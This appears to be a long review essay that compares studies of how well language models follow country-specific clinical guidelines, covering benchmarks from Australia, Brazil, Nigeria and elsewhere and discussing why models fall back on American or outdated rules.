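In *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 24 patients with common infections, from sore throats to urinary infections. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini, Copilot, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smallest version of Llama 3.1. They marked the answers against national guidelines for Ireland, the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States. They named the country in the question, although the American results seem to come from questions that named none.

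One general practitioner from each country answered the same cases and was marked against that country's guideline. Only 12 of the 24 patients needed an antibiotic, so each of those cases accounts for about eight percentage points in the choice and dose rows. The table averages the paper's results across the six models and across the four doctors.

| Correct answers | US | UK | Ireland | Norway | Four GPs, own country |
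|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to prescribe | 97% | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| Which antibiotic | 85% | 71% | 83% | 56% | 73% |
| Dose and duration | 40% | 31% | 18% | 6% | 56% |
| Correct guideline cited | 73% | 60% | 20% | 8% | 100% |

The models were about equally good in every country at deciding whether a patient needed an antibiotic. Their accuracy differed more between countries as the questions became more specific. ChatGPT gave the right dose and duration in nine of the 12 American cases and in none of the Norwegian ones. Doctors did much better than the models on dose and duration, even though they answered as they would on an ordinary working day, but they still missed nearly half.

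A bias toward American guidelines explains only part of this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right dose and duration in 11 of the 12 British cases but only six of the American ones. It chose the right antibiotic every time for the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and half the time for Norway. Norway's guideline is in Norwegian and the questions were all in English, so the Norwegian scores may be low because the models' training data contained little of it. Nguyen and colleagues didn't trace the wrong answers to their sources, and many of the 24 cases may not have been divergent.

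ChatGPT cited the right guideline in 96% of the British cases and 8% of the Irish ones, although the two countries share a language. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that none of the newer models it covers, including GPT-5, could correctly name guidelines more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international organisation. GPT-5 beat the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most places but not for mainland China. This hints at a home advantage that the brain-scan study couldn't have detected in DeepSeek R1, though naming a guideline is different from following it.

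The antibiotic study is old and small, and one doctor can't represent a country. The paper came out in March 2025 but dates its questions to August 2025, presumably a misprint for 2024. The averages here come from the paper's tables, which disagree with some figures in its text.

### Bowel cancer screening from four cities

In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) examined whether ChatGPT adapts to its user's location. Earlier studies of ChatGPT and bowel cancer had reported 45% accuracy in Argentina and 86.7% in South Korea, but the studies used different questions, so comparing their results couldn't isolate the effect of the country.

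On 18 April 2025, four doctors and researchers submitted the same 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from Hamilton in Canada, London, Verona in Italy and Cluj-Napoca in Romania. The cases covered whom to screen, how to interpret the tests and how soon to repeat them. The prompts named no medical society and, as the paper describes them, were identical in all four cities, so the location of the user's connection may have been almost the only indication of which country's guidelines to follow.

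| Asked from | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 34 (63.0%) | 15 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 30 (55.6%) | 17 | 7 |
| Canada | 27 (50.0%) | 23 | 4 |
| Romania | 22 (40.7%) | 32 | 0 |

ChatGPT gave fully correct answers for all four countries in only four of the 54 cases. Some errors were about timing. For a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed, ChatGPT recommended screening every year, while the guidelines recommended every three years. Zeng and colleagues also found answers whose headings didn't match the advice underneath, which could mislead a doctor who skims.

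The ranking of countries is much less informative. Italy and Romania have no national guidelines for some of the questions, so two surgeons in each country judged the answers by regional practice. For Romania, the last 24 cases in the results table are all marked as partly correct. So many identical marks in a row probably reflect the missing guidelines rather than the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Italy's first place could also be due to its guidelines, which the paper describes as "more flexible", rather than to better answers.

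These results don't suggest that ChatGPT prefers American guidelines, but the study was poorly suited to detecting such a preference because it had no American arm. The closest substitute was Canada, where the researchers marked answers against North American guidelines, and Canada came third. If ChatGPT had simply given everyone American advice, Canada would probably have ranked higher, although differences in marking make that comparison shaky.

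### Does it help to state the country?

In all four studies, models failed to give the local recommendation in a large share of cases for at least some countries. In the three that included the United States, average scores were highest there. The studies differ on how strongly models favor American guidelines, and the most likely reasons are the age of the models and what they were told about the patient's location.

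The models in Google's test had the location, while those in the brain-scan study did not, at least in the part that produced 27 American answers out of 30. A small experiment suggests that this difference can matter a great deal. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described one patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the seven models in Google's test. The patient was 38 and had had two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong asked 30 times in each of six languages whether the patient should go to an emergency room or make a doctor's appointment.

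When the question was in English and gave no location, the model chose the emergency room 30% of the time. The figure fell to 6.7% when Wong added that the patient was in Tokyo, and to zero for Mumbai. It was also zero in Japanese, but rose to 46.7% when the question placed the patient in the United States. The model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language and never mentioned geography in its explanations.

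Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's habits. This fits most of the results but not all. When the patient was in the United States, the model chose the emergency room 96.7% of the time in Chinese and only 40% in English. If it were just applying American habits, the two figures should be close, so something else about the combination of a foreign language and an American location must have affected the answer. Wong also had no guideline to compare the answers with, so the experiment shows that the advice changed, but not whether it changed correctly.

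Language mattered far less in the two studies that graded answers against guidelines or local practice. Translating the brain-scan cases into French changed a few answers. ChatGPT-4.5 got 35 screening cases fully right when asked in Italian and 34 when asked from Italy in English. For Romania, it got 22 fully right in either language. Wong's patient was deliberately a borderline case, which probably made the answer easier to change. For now, a doctor in Italy has little reason to expect that asking in Italian will produce Italian guidance.

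Stating the country is more likely to help, but it would probably not have been enough for the older models in the brain-scan study. They got most of the non-American questions wrong even when the question named the exact guideline, which is a much stronger hint than a city. The antibiotic questions for Norway named the country, and the models still chose the wrong drug nearly half the time. Google's newer models did better when given only a location, but they were tested on different diseases and marked by a different method. Running the 30 brain-scan cases again on current models, with and without the words "in Lille", would show how much of that improvement comes from the models and how much from stating the location.

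## How well do models know one country's own rules?

A test built on two conflicting guidelines shows which one a model's answers follow more often. A medical practice in Melbourne also needs to know how often the model states the Australian rule correctly. Several tests from 2026 each measure this kind of accuracy for a single country.

### An Australian test with 142 questions

Epstein's AusClinBench, from October 2026, is the most detailed of these tests. Of its 142 questions, 52 concern what doctors may bill to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and 33 concern vaccination and screening. The rest cover the conditions for a subsidised prescription (24), warning signs that call for urgent action (20), and the professional obligations that Ahpra oversees (13). Epstein published 30 of the questions and kept the others private to make developers less likely to train future models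 on them.

Each question describes a short situation and has one answer that anyone can check against an official source. In one of the public questions, a practice wants its website to quote three genuine Google reviews in which patients praise a named doctor. The model has to say whether this is legal and give the maximum penalty for an individual. It is illegal, and the maximum is 60,000 Australian dollars. Only 12 of the 28 models got both parts right without help.

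The models answer by filling in a form, and a program compares each field with the answer key. A model that identifies the ban but gets the penalty wrong scores nothing. Models can also use the form to decline to answer. Every model receives instructions to follow Australian rules rather than another country's practice, which few doctors would think to include in their own questions.

Epstein tested the 28 models between July and October 2026. This table shows ten of them, including the highest and lowest scorers.

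| Model | Correct unaided | Confident errors | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.1% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 25.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 69.3% | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
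| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain because the test is short. Claude Opus 5.5's score is less comparable because it ran through a different service from the other nine models, with some settings unrecorded. A model's price is a poor guide to how well it knows local rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash both have list prices under a dollar per million tokens (small pieces of text), yet they scored 79.6% and 53.3%.

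Confident errors ranged from 6.6% to 47.8% across models. These errors matter more than declined answers because a doctor will look up the rule if the software declines to answer, but may put a wrong answer straight into a bill or prescription. Most models hardly ever declined, but Kimi K2.6 declined about one question in seven. It therefore made slightly fewer confident errors than Claude Opus 4.8, even though its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower.

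The scores leave out five vaccination questions on which the Australian guideline gives no directive. The correct answer to these was that the evidence is insufficient, but the models gave a directive in 115 of 140 answers (82%).

Accuracy also depended on the subject. Across all 28 models, it was 87.6% for vaccination and screening, 79.3% for urgent warning signs, 77.7% for professional obligations, 64.8% for Medicare billing and 56.0% for drug subsidy rules. Even GPT-6 Astra Pro got 5 of the 24 subsidy questions wrong. A practice that used a model mainly to check vaccination schedules would therefore see fewer errors than the overall score suggests, and one that used it to draft subsidy applications would see more.

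### Most of the errors are failures of recall

Epstein asked every question a second time, including the passage of the rule he had used to write the answer. This separates models that don't produce the rule from models that can't apply it. If a model gets a question wrong without the passage but right with it, the error is a recall failure.

Excluding declined answers and a few unsuitable questions, a model answered a question wrong at least once in 791 cases. Of these, 684 (86%) were recall failures, in which the model was wrong unaided but right when given the rule. In 81 cases the model was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right unaided but wrong when given the rule.

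Some of the recall failures were very easy to fix because the model could copy part of the answer from the passage. On 37 questions, the passage contains part of the answer word for word, as with the penalty for using patients' reviews. But recall failures made up 92% of the failures on those questions and 81% on the others, so copying doesn't explain most of the result.

The strict marking had also made models look worse at applying rules than they were. In an earlier version of the test, a model that wrote "the entire limb" got no credit because the answer key had "entire_limb". Epstein added a list of options to nine such questions, and the number of cases where a model was wrong both times fell from 168 to 77. Some of that improvement may have come from the new format, since choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer.

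In a few cases, models clearly did fail to apply a rule. One rule has an exception for "exceptional circumstances", and the correct answer depended on noticing it. Even when given the passage, 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied.

### Old rules were more common than foreign ones

To find out what models gave in place of the current rule, Epstein took the 571 wrong answers that ten models gave in July and searched official sources for the values in them. Of the 153 answers he could classify, 66% gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% gave a rule from another country, and 12% gave a value that appears in no rule.

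About 34 of the 571 answers, or 6%, came from foreign rules. The true share could be much higher, because nobody knows where the 418 unclassified answers came from.

AusClinBench probably understates how often models use foreign rules in practice. Its instructions warned against using them, and 89 of its 142 questions are about billing, subsidies and professional obligations. A model that doesn't know an Australian billing code can't easily substitute an American rule, because American guidelines contain no alternative. The test mostly measures knowledge of national policy, and it covers the choice of treatment less than the brain-scan or antibiotic studies do.

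Outdated rules are a problem for American patients too, because a model that prefers American guidance may still give their doctors an old version of it. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice* from December 2025 with the one from September 2026 and found 140 topics with important changes. They wrote 630 patient cases that depended on those changes. Without help, seven Gemini models gave the updated recommendation 70.9% of the time on average, and they often gave the old one instead.

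In July, Epstein also let the ten models search the web. All of them improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. Searching also improved their answers to some questions he had written for which the easiest answer to find online is an old or foreign rule, though he had expected it to make those answers worse. He hasn't repeated the experiment with the newer models, and he has since changed the marking, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

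### Rules for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients

Australia has separate funding, vaccination and treatment rules for many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients. Twenty of Epstein's questions depend on these rules or on guidance written for these patients. The models got 79.5% of them right, compared with 69.8% of the other questions. But most of the 20 are in the easier subjects, and when Epstein compared questions on the same subject, he found no clear difference.

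Two questions mentioned earlier are more concerning. All 28 models gave the wrong answer on the recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. On ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave the foreign antibiotic dose. A doctor who trusted that answer would give a child the wrong dose by Australian standards. When the models had the relevant rule, all 28 got the vaccine question right and 27 got the dose right.

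Four questions covered the same situation for two patients, one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander and one non-Indigenous. In 112 answers, the models made 13 mistakes about the Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient and six about the non-Indigenous patient. In six of the 13, they gave the value for the general population. With so few mistakes, the difference could be due to chance.

The question with the outdated answer key is also one of the 20. It concerns acute rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart. After an attack, patients take antibiotics for years to prevent another. The question is how long, at minimum, an Aboriginal teenager who has had one attack and has no heart damage should take them. Epstein took the answer in his key, ten years or until the age of 21, from a 2017 review. But the Australian guideline had changed the minimum in 2020 to five years after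 the last attack or until the age of 21, whichever is longer.

Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current period and were marked wrong, while eight gave the 2017 answer and were marked correct. Epstein's software confirmed that each quoted sentence was still in its source, but it didn't catch this error, which he found while analysing the results.

The correction changed each model's score by only 0.7 points. There may be other mistakes, because one general practitioner wrote all 142 answer keys and no independent clinician has reviewed them. Agreement among the models doesn't reliably show which keys are wrong. On the rheumatic fever question, most models were right and the key was wrong, but on one billing question eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source.

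### Would doctors know the rules?

Epstein didn't give the test to any doctors, so we don't know whether 56% on drug subsidies is better or worse than a general practitioner would score from memory. In his experience, prescribing software supplies most of those details anyway. The practical danger is then that an AI assistant contradicts the software and the doctor believes the assistant.

Other studies suggest doctors' knowledge of guidelines is far from perfect. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write management plans for 200 cases drawn from US editions of *BMJ Best Practice*. The physicians could use ordinary reference works but no AI. Their plans fully matched the recommendations in 50.5% of cases and 30.2% of those that belonged to specialist care.

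That is a harsh measure of what the physicians knew. More than half of the cases were outside everyday primary care, and physicians tend to write short notes that leave out steps a model would list. Only 2% of their plans contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with 51 local doctors in Kenya. The 507 cases came from Kenyan nurses, who described the kinds of patients they see. Six experienced family physicians practising in Kenya rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For agreement with medical guidelines, the 51 doctors' answers averaged 2.86, and the five models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72.

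More than half of the doctors had under a year of experience. They wrote each answer by hand in 10 to 15 minutes, so they may have lost marks for missing details. They did much better on attention to local culture and resources, scoring 4.33 compared with 4.86 for o3, the best model.

Mwaniki and colleagues told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. But the raters judged agreement with "established medical guidelines" in general, so a sound answer based on British or international advice could have earned full marks. The study is good evidence that the models gave fuller and safer advice than inexperienced doctors, but weaker evidence that they knew Kenya's own protocols.

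### Brazil's official protocols

Brazil's Unified Health System covers more than 200 million people, and its managers must adopt the health ministry's clinical guidelines. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) built two tests from all 178 guidelines.

One test has 1,780 statements that the model has to mark true or false. In each pair of statements, one reports a fact from a guideline and the other changes a detail such as the dose, how the drug is given or the interval between check-ups. The second test has 890 open questions, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers against the guideline text.

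| Model, without help | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 79% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 70% |

The true-or-false scores are higher than the share of facts the models know, because guessing alone gets half of the statements right. A model that knew 56% of the facts and guessed the rest would score 78%.

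Some systems also tended to answer "true" too often. Half of the statements were true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "true" 63.3% of the time. Given its accuracy, it must have accepted about a third of the false statements and rejected fewer than a tenth of the true ones. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, answered "true" 69.6% of the time. A doctor who asks "Is the dose 10 mg?" is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer when the dose is not 10 mg, so it would be safer to ask what the dose is.

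Abonizio and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, further on about 70 million tokens of text that other models had written from the 178 guidelines. Its score rose from 59.4% to 83.9% on the true-or-false test and from 27.9% to 85.4% on the open questions, ahead of all the larger models. These scores cover the half of the guidelines that the researchers had kept out of the model's practice questions, though it had read rewritten versions of those guidelines. The result fits the Australian finding that models mostly don't know the rule, rather than being unable to use it.

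The tests have weaknesses that favour some models. GPT-5.2 wrote the true-or-false statements and was also one of the models tested. Some of the researchers work for Brazilian AI companies, which have an interest in showing that a locally trained model can outperform others. The questions also come straight from the guidelines, so they test whether a model can recall a protocol but not whether it would apply the protocol to a patient who doesn't mention it.

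### Two European tests that say less than they seem to

In Germany, *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI products on 26 questions about hip replacement. Three orthopaedic surgeons compared the answers with the German national guideline. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, they rated 25 of the 26 answers from each model as good or excellent.

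Easier questions probably explain this result. The two models are old, and the researchers collected their answers between November 2024 and February 2025, so it would be odd if they knew German rules better than much newer models know Australian ones. The questions described no particular patient and covered matters such as diagnosis, imaging and the risks to reduce before surgery, which a model can often answer well from general medical knowledge. The surgeons could also rate an answer as good despite minor inaccuracies, whereas in the Australian test a model loses the whole mark for a small error in a number.

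*Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents about 500 patient scenarios created from ten guidelines for England. The researchers gave models the guideline text, asked them to copy out the sentence that answered the question, and measured how closely the wording matched. On one measure of shared words, where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 scored 0.62, GPT-5 0.54 and DeepSeek-R1 0.43. This ranking shows little about which model knows English guidance best, because the models were given the text and could lose points for adding a correct explanation.

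### Thirty-two thousand recommendations

CPGBench is by far the largest of these tests. Its paper, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, came out in March 2026. The researchers collected 3,418 guideline documents from the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, Australia, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, the World Health Organization and one other international body. They then used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations.

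For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor in which the doctor gives that recommendation. The researchers cut the conversation off just before that point and asked the model being tested to write the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

GPT-5, the best of the eight models, was correct in 63.2% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 50.0%, and the smallest version of Llama 3 in 21.8%. Every model did slightly worse on the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or serious harm within days, with GPT-5 falling to 61.3%. The models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

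GPT-5 had an adherence rate of 63.2%, but it didn't necessarily contradict the guideline in the other 36.8% of cases. A reply failed if it left the recommendation out, even if everything in it was correct. A sensible doctor who asked another question first and gave the advice one turn later would also fail. The researchers didn't select recommendations on which countries differ, so many of the failures would be failures in any country.

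The models did much better when they were given the whole conversation and had to pick out the recommendation, with success rates from 71.1% to 89.6%. The paper interprets this as a gap between knowing a guideline and applying it. I put less weight on that interpretation, because a model can recognise medical advice in a conversation without having seen the guideline it comes from.

The clearest differences between countries appeared when the models had to name the guideline that a recommendation came from. Most models were best at naming British, American and World Health Organization guidelines. Four of the eight models never correctly named a guideline from a smaller international body, a European society for digestive disorders. The Chinese models' advantage over GPT-5 on mainland Chinese guidelines was also in naming them.

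The answer keys may be out of date, as with the Australian question on rheumatic fever. The researchers left out guidelines that a website had marked as archived, but where a site gave no status, they kept everything dated 2015 or later. Some of the 32,155 recommendations have probably been replaced, and a model that gave the newer advice would be marked wrong.

### Northern Nigeria, in English and Hausa

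All of these tests used either models that run in large data centres or on powerful computers, or questions in languages with plenty of medical text. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested five models small enough to run offline on a clinic's own computer, along with one leading model, Gemini. They wrote 12 questions on malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease, and asked each in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and nearby countries.

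Each disease had four questions: one about treatment, one describing an emergency, one inviting the model to approve something dangerous, and one about whether a traditional remedy would be enough. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and wants to stop taking the drugs. Nigeria's national programme requires six months of treatment, and stopping early can produce drug-resistant disease.

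Two fluent Hausa speakers marked the 128 answers against Nigerian national guidance. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Five small models, average | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 1.83 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 1.83 | −0.33 |
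| Malaria, all six models | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Tuberculosis, all six models | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Sickle cell disease, all six models | 1.85 | −0.30 |

The small models failed in different ways. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma timed out without answering most of the Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 answered a sizeable minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated East African language. A patient would probably ignore such answers, but fluent, wrong advice is more dangerous. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers especially often.

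In the initial count, the small models gave harmful replies 38% of the time in Hausa, compared with 5% in English. But the two markers disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency was harmful or merely useless. After Gabriel and colleagues settled on a rule, the Hausa figure was 25%.

The study is small, neither person who marked the answers had clinical training, and some of Gemini's answers are missing because of technical errors. The paper also doesn't identify which editions of the Nigerian guidelines it used. The drop for the small models is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain it, but the exact scores are not very reliable.

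Most of these errors are not regulatory non-alignment, in which a model follows another country's sound protocol. Nigeria's malaria guidance, for example, requires a test before treatment, recommends artemisinin-based drug combinations and forbids chloroquine for the most dangerous form of the disease. International advice is much the same, so a model that recommends chloroquine to a patient in Kano is giving an answer that would be wrong in most of the world.

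## Why do models fall back on another country's rules?

Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute the American answers in their brain-scan study mainly to training data, and partly to the people who rate models' answers during training. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. Experiments outside medicine and Wong's experiment on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) provide better evidence on causes.

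### Mostly American text

Bazerbachi and colleagues note that English made up 93% of the training text of an earlier GPT model, and American sources dominate medical writing in English. If the American stroke protocol appears far more often than the French one in a model's training text, the model will tend to give the American protocol when asked about a stroke.

Outsiders can't check how often each protocol appears in a leading model's training data, because developers keep that data confidential. Bazerbachi and colleagues therefore rely on indirect evidence from a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines, nearly all of them European or North American. That study, *Lung cancer research and its citation on clinical practice guidelines* (Pallari, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021), found that American research supplied 44.8% of the references in American guidelines and 31.8% in all the others, although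 the United States produced only 22.6% of the world's lung cancer papers. (Bazerbachi and colleagues give the American share of citations as 30.6%, but that figure is the American share of all lung cancer papers from 2004 to 2008.) *Differential research impact in cancer practice guidelines' evidence base* (Pallari, Fox and Lewison, 2018) found that American research was also the largest source of references in 101 European and British cancer guidelines.

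These figures show only where the evidence came from. A Norwegian panel can read an American trial and still recommend something different to suit Norwegian hospitals. Nearly every country in the lung cancer study also cited its own research more than its output would predict, Norway by a factor of 15. The citation counts make it plausible that American work dominates medical text, but they don't measure how often each country's guideline appears in a model's training data.

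The French and Chinese models' results are better evidence that the American default comes from training text. If American engineers or raters had caused it, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 should have shown less of it than GPT-o3 did. Bazerbachi and colleagues conclude that all three models learned it from the same body of text. But developers also train models on other models' judgments. GPT-4 supplied the feedback for three of the four chat models in Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 could have picked up the American default that way too, though there is no evidence that they did.

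The Brazilian experiment showed that extra training on local guidelines can greatly improve a model's knowledge of them, but it didn't show that an abundance of American text causes models to give answers that follow American guidelines. Researchers could test this by training the same model on different mixtures of guidelines, or by counting how often each guideline appears in the public training data of an open model such as OLMo. Until someone does this, training data is the most likely explanation, but it is still an inference.

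### The same default outside medicine

Models also give American answers to questions outside medicine. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as what the emergency phone number or legal drinking age is, without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average. It would have appeared in 26% if models had given it only as often as it was correct locally.

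In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer but needlessly added the American one. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, which is the closest parallel to regulatory non-alignment. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American constitution.

Among countries that share a language, the models favoured the more populous ones. In English, they gave American answers too often and Australian, New Zealand and South African ones too rarely. Population, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 41% of the variation between countries. We would expect roughly this pattern if models reflect how much people have written about each country, although population is only a crude measure of that.

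### Do human raters reward American medicine?

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to follow instructions, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest, citing only a 2023 magazine article, that many raters are crowd-workers who judge answers by American rules. Ryan and colleagues mention that an influential 2022 model was trained to suit mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but we can't infer from this how such people would rate an answer based on a Korean stroke protocol.

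Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, using 245 survey questions on subjects such as politics and religion. The training moved the models' answers towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia. The same pattern may well not hold in medicine, but if it did, preference training would do little to explain why models neglect European guidelines. Most of the feedback used in the training came from GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about human raters.

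Biased ratings don't always produce a biased model. One of the four chat models, Starling, learned from a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a person. On a set of questions about countries, the reward model rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States, but Starling didn't seem to acquire this bias.

In every family of open models that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, the versions later trained to follow instructions gave American answers more often than the versions trained only on text. This is probably because the instruction-trained models listed more answers per question, and the United States was usually among the extras. The increase in the number of answers and the increase in American ones had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. So the later training can make American answers more common, at least on everyday facts, even if no rater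 prefers American rules, and whether raters reward American medicine is still a guess.

### Questions that don't name a country

Doctors have no reason to tell a colleague in the same hospital which country they are in, and they may not think to tell a chatbot either. If they don't, the model has to guess the country.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers also tested seven models on names, cities and customs, comparing questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with English questions that began by saying which country the user lived in. Stating the country usually worked better by more than ten percentage points, and in one case by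 68. Adding a single local word, such as a dish or a city, closed much of the gap.

The models evidently had local knowledge that they didn't use when the language of the question was the only cue. In one model, the researchers could get local answers by adjusting its internal activity, without mentioning the country.

A missing location can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the brain-scan study often failed even when the question named the guideline. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes from more accurate models than from less accurate ones. Better models may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

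### The same headache in six languages

Wong's June 2026 experiment measured how medical advice changes when a model has to guess the location. The patient's symptoms could mean anything from a tension headache to dangerous pressure in the skull. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the emergency room over a doctor's appointment, based on 30 runs per figure.

| Language of the question | No location given | Patient in the United States |
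|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The model's average severity ratings hardly varied between languages (7.7 to 8.0 out of 10). Placing the patient in Tokyo or Mumbai lowered the English rate.

A poor Japanese version of the symptoms could have explained the zero in that row. To check, Wong had the model translate the Japanese question into English and then answer it. The model chose the emergency room in 11 of 30 runs (36.7%), close to the rate for the original English. The Japanese text had therefore kept the alarming details, and the model gave different advice because the question was in Japanese.

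Wong interprets these measurements to mean that the model guesses a country from the language. This fits the Japanese result, since Wong describes Japan as a country where patients normally go to a clinic first. It also fits the small change when Wong added an American location to the English question, because the model may already have assumed one. It fits the Arabic result less well, because the rate was the same as in English even though Arabic is spoken in many countries and the United States isn't an obvious guess.

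The experiment covered one model and one set of symptoms. With 30 runs, an observed rate of 30% could reflect a true rate of about 17% to 48%, so the Chinese and Spanish rates can't be told apart from the English one. The formatting instructions were always in English, and no independent native speakers or medical professionals checked that the six versions were equivalent.

### Why French made so little difference to the brain scans

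The small effect of French in the brain-scan study is compatible with Wong's result because the two tasks were different. Gemini could already suggest either an emergency room or a doctor's appointment, and both were defensible, so a weak hint about the country could change its choice. To answer a brain-scan question correctly, a model had to recall what a particular document recommends. Inferring that the patient was in France wouldn't have helped a model that couldn't recall this.

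French was also a poor hint about which country's guidelines to follow in that study. Some of the non-American guidelines were British, and a question in French gives a model no reason to follow them. French is an official language in 29 countries, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, while Japanese points to only one.

Changing the language of a question can also have two opposite effects. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers about 80 models and 13 places, reports that asking in the local language generally gave models better access to local cultural knowledge, but their weaker command of the language often hid the gain. That weakness probably matters less for French than for a language with little text available, such as Hausa.

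The two experiments also used different models, released about a year apart. Giving both tasks to the same model in French and Japanese would show how much of the contrast comes from the questions.

### Should the answer be the same in every language?

If the language of a question can change the advice, an obvious remedy is to train models to give the same answer in every language. Bui and colleagues explain that most multilingual medical tests, including HealMed, are already designed with this goal and count any difference between languages as a mistake.

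That makes sense for questions about how a drug works, but it can penalise good local advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study of a chatbot that answered Indian women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. Under HealthBench's criteria, the chatbot lost marks because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law.

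Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals whether answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the culture of each language. Among the medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred the same answer in every language. Only the German figure differed significantly from an even split. At least three-quarters of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Bui and colleagues conclude that neither approach is clearly better, partly because nobody has tested which one leads to better results for the people asking.

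Neither option in the survey mentions where the patient is. A Turkish speaker in Berlin needs advice in Turkish that follows the German protocol, so the answer for a given patient in a given place should be the same in every language. But a model that gave the American answer in every language would pass a consistency test and still contradict other countries' protocols wherever they differ from that answer. Wong similarly argues that language should determine how a model communicates, not what it recommends, and that a model should ask for the location if it doesn't know it.

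### Old rules can look like foreign ones

Some answers that seem to follow another country's rules actually follow outdated rules from the right country. A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training, and the training text mixes documents from many years, often without showing which ones have been replaced. There is usually far more text about a rule that stood for a decade than about its recent replacement. Outdated Australian rules accounted for most of the errors that Epstein could classify.

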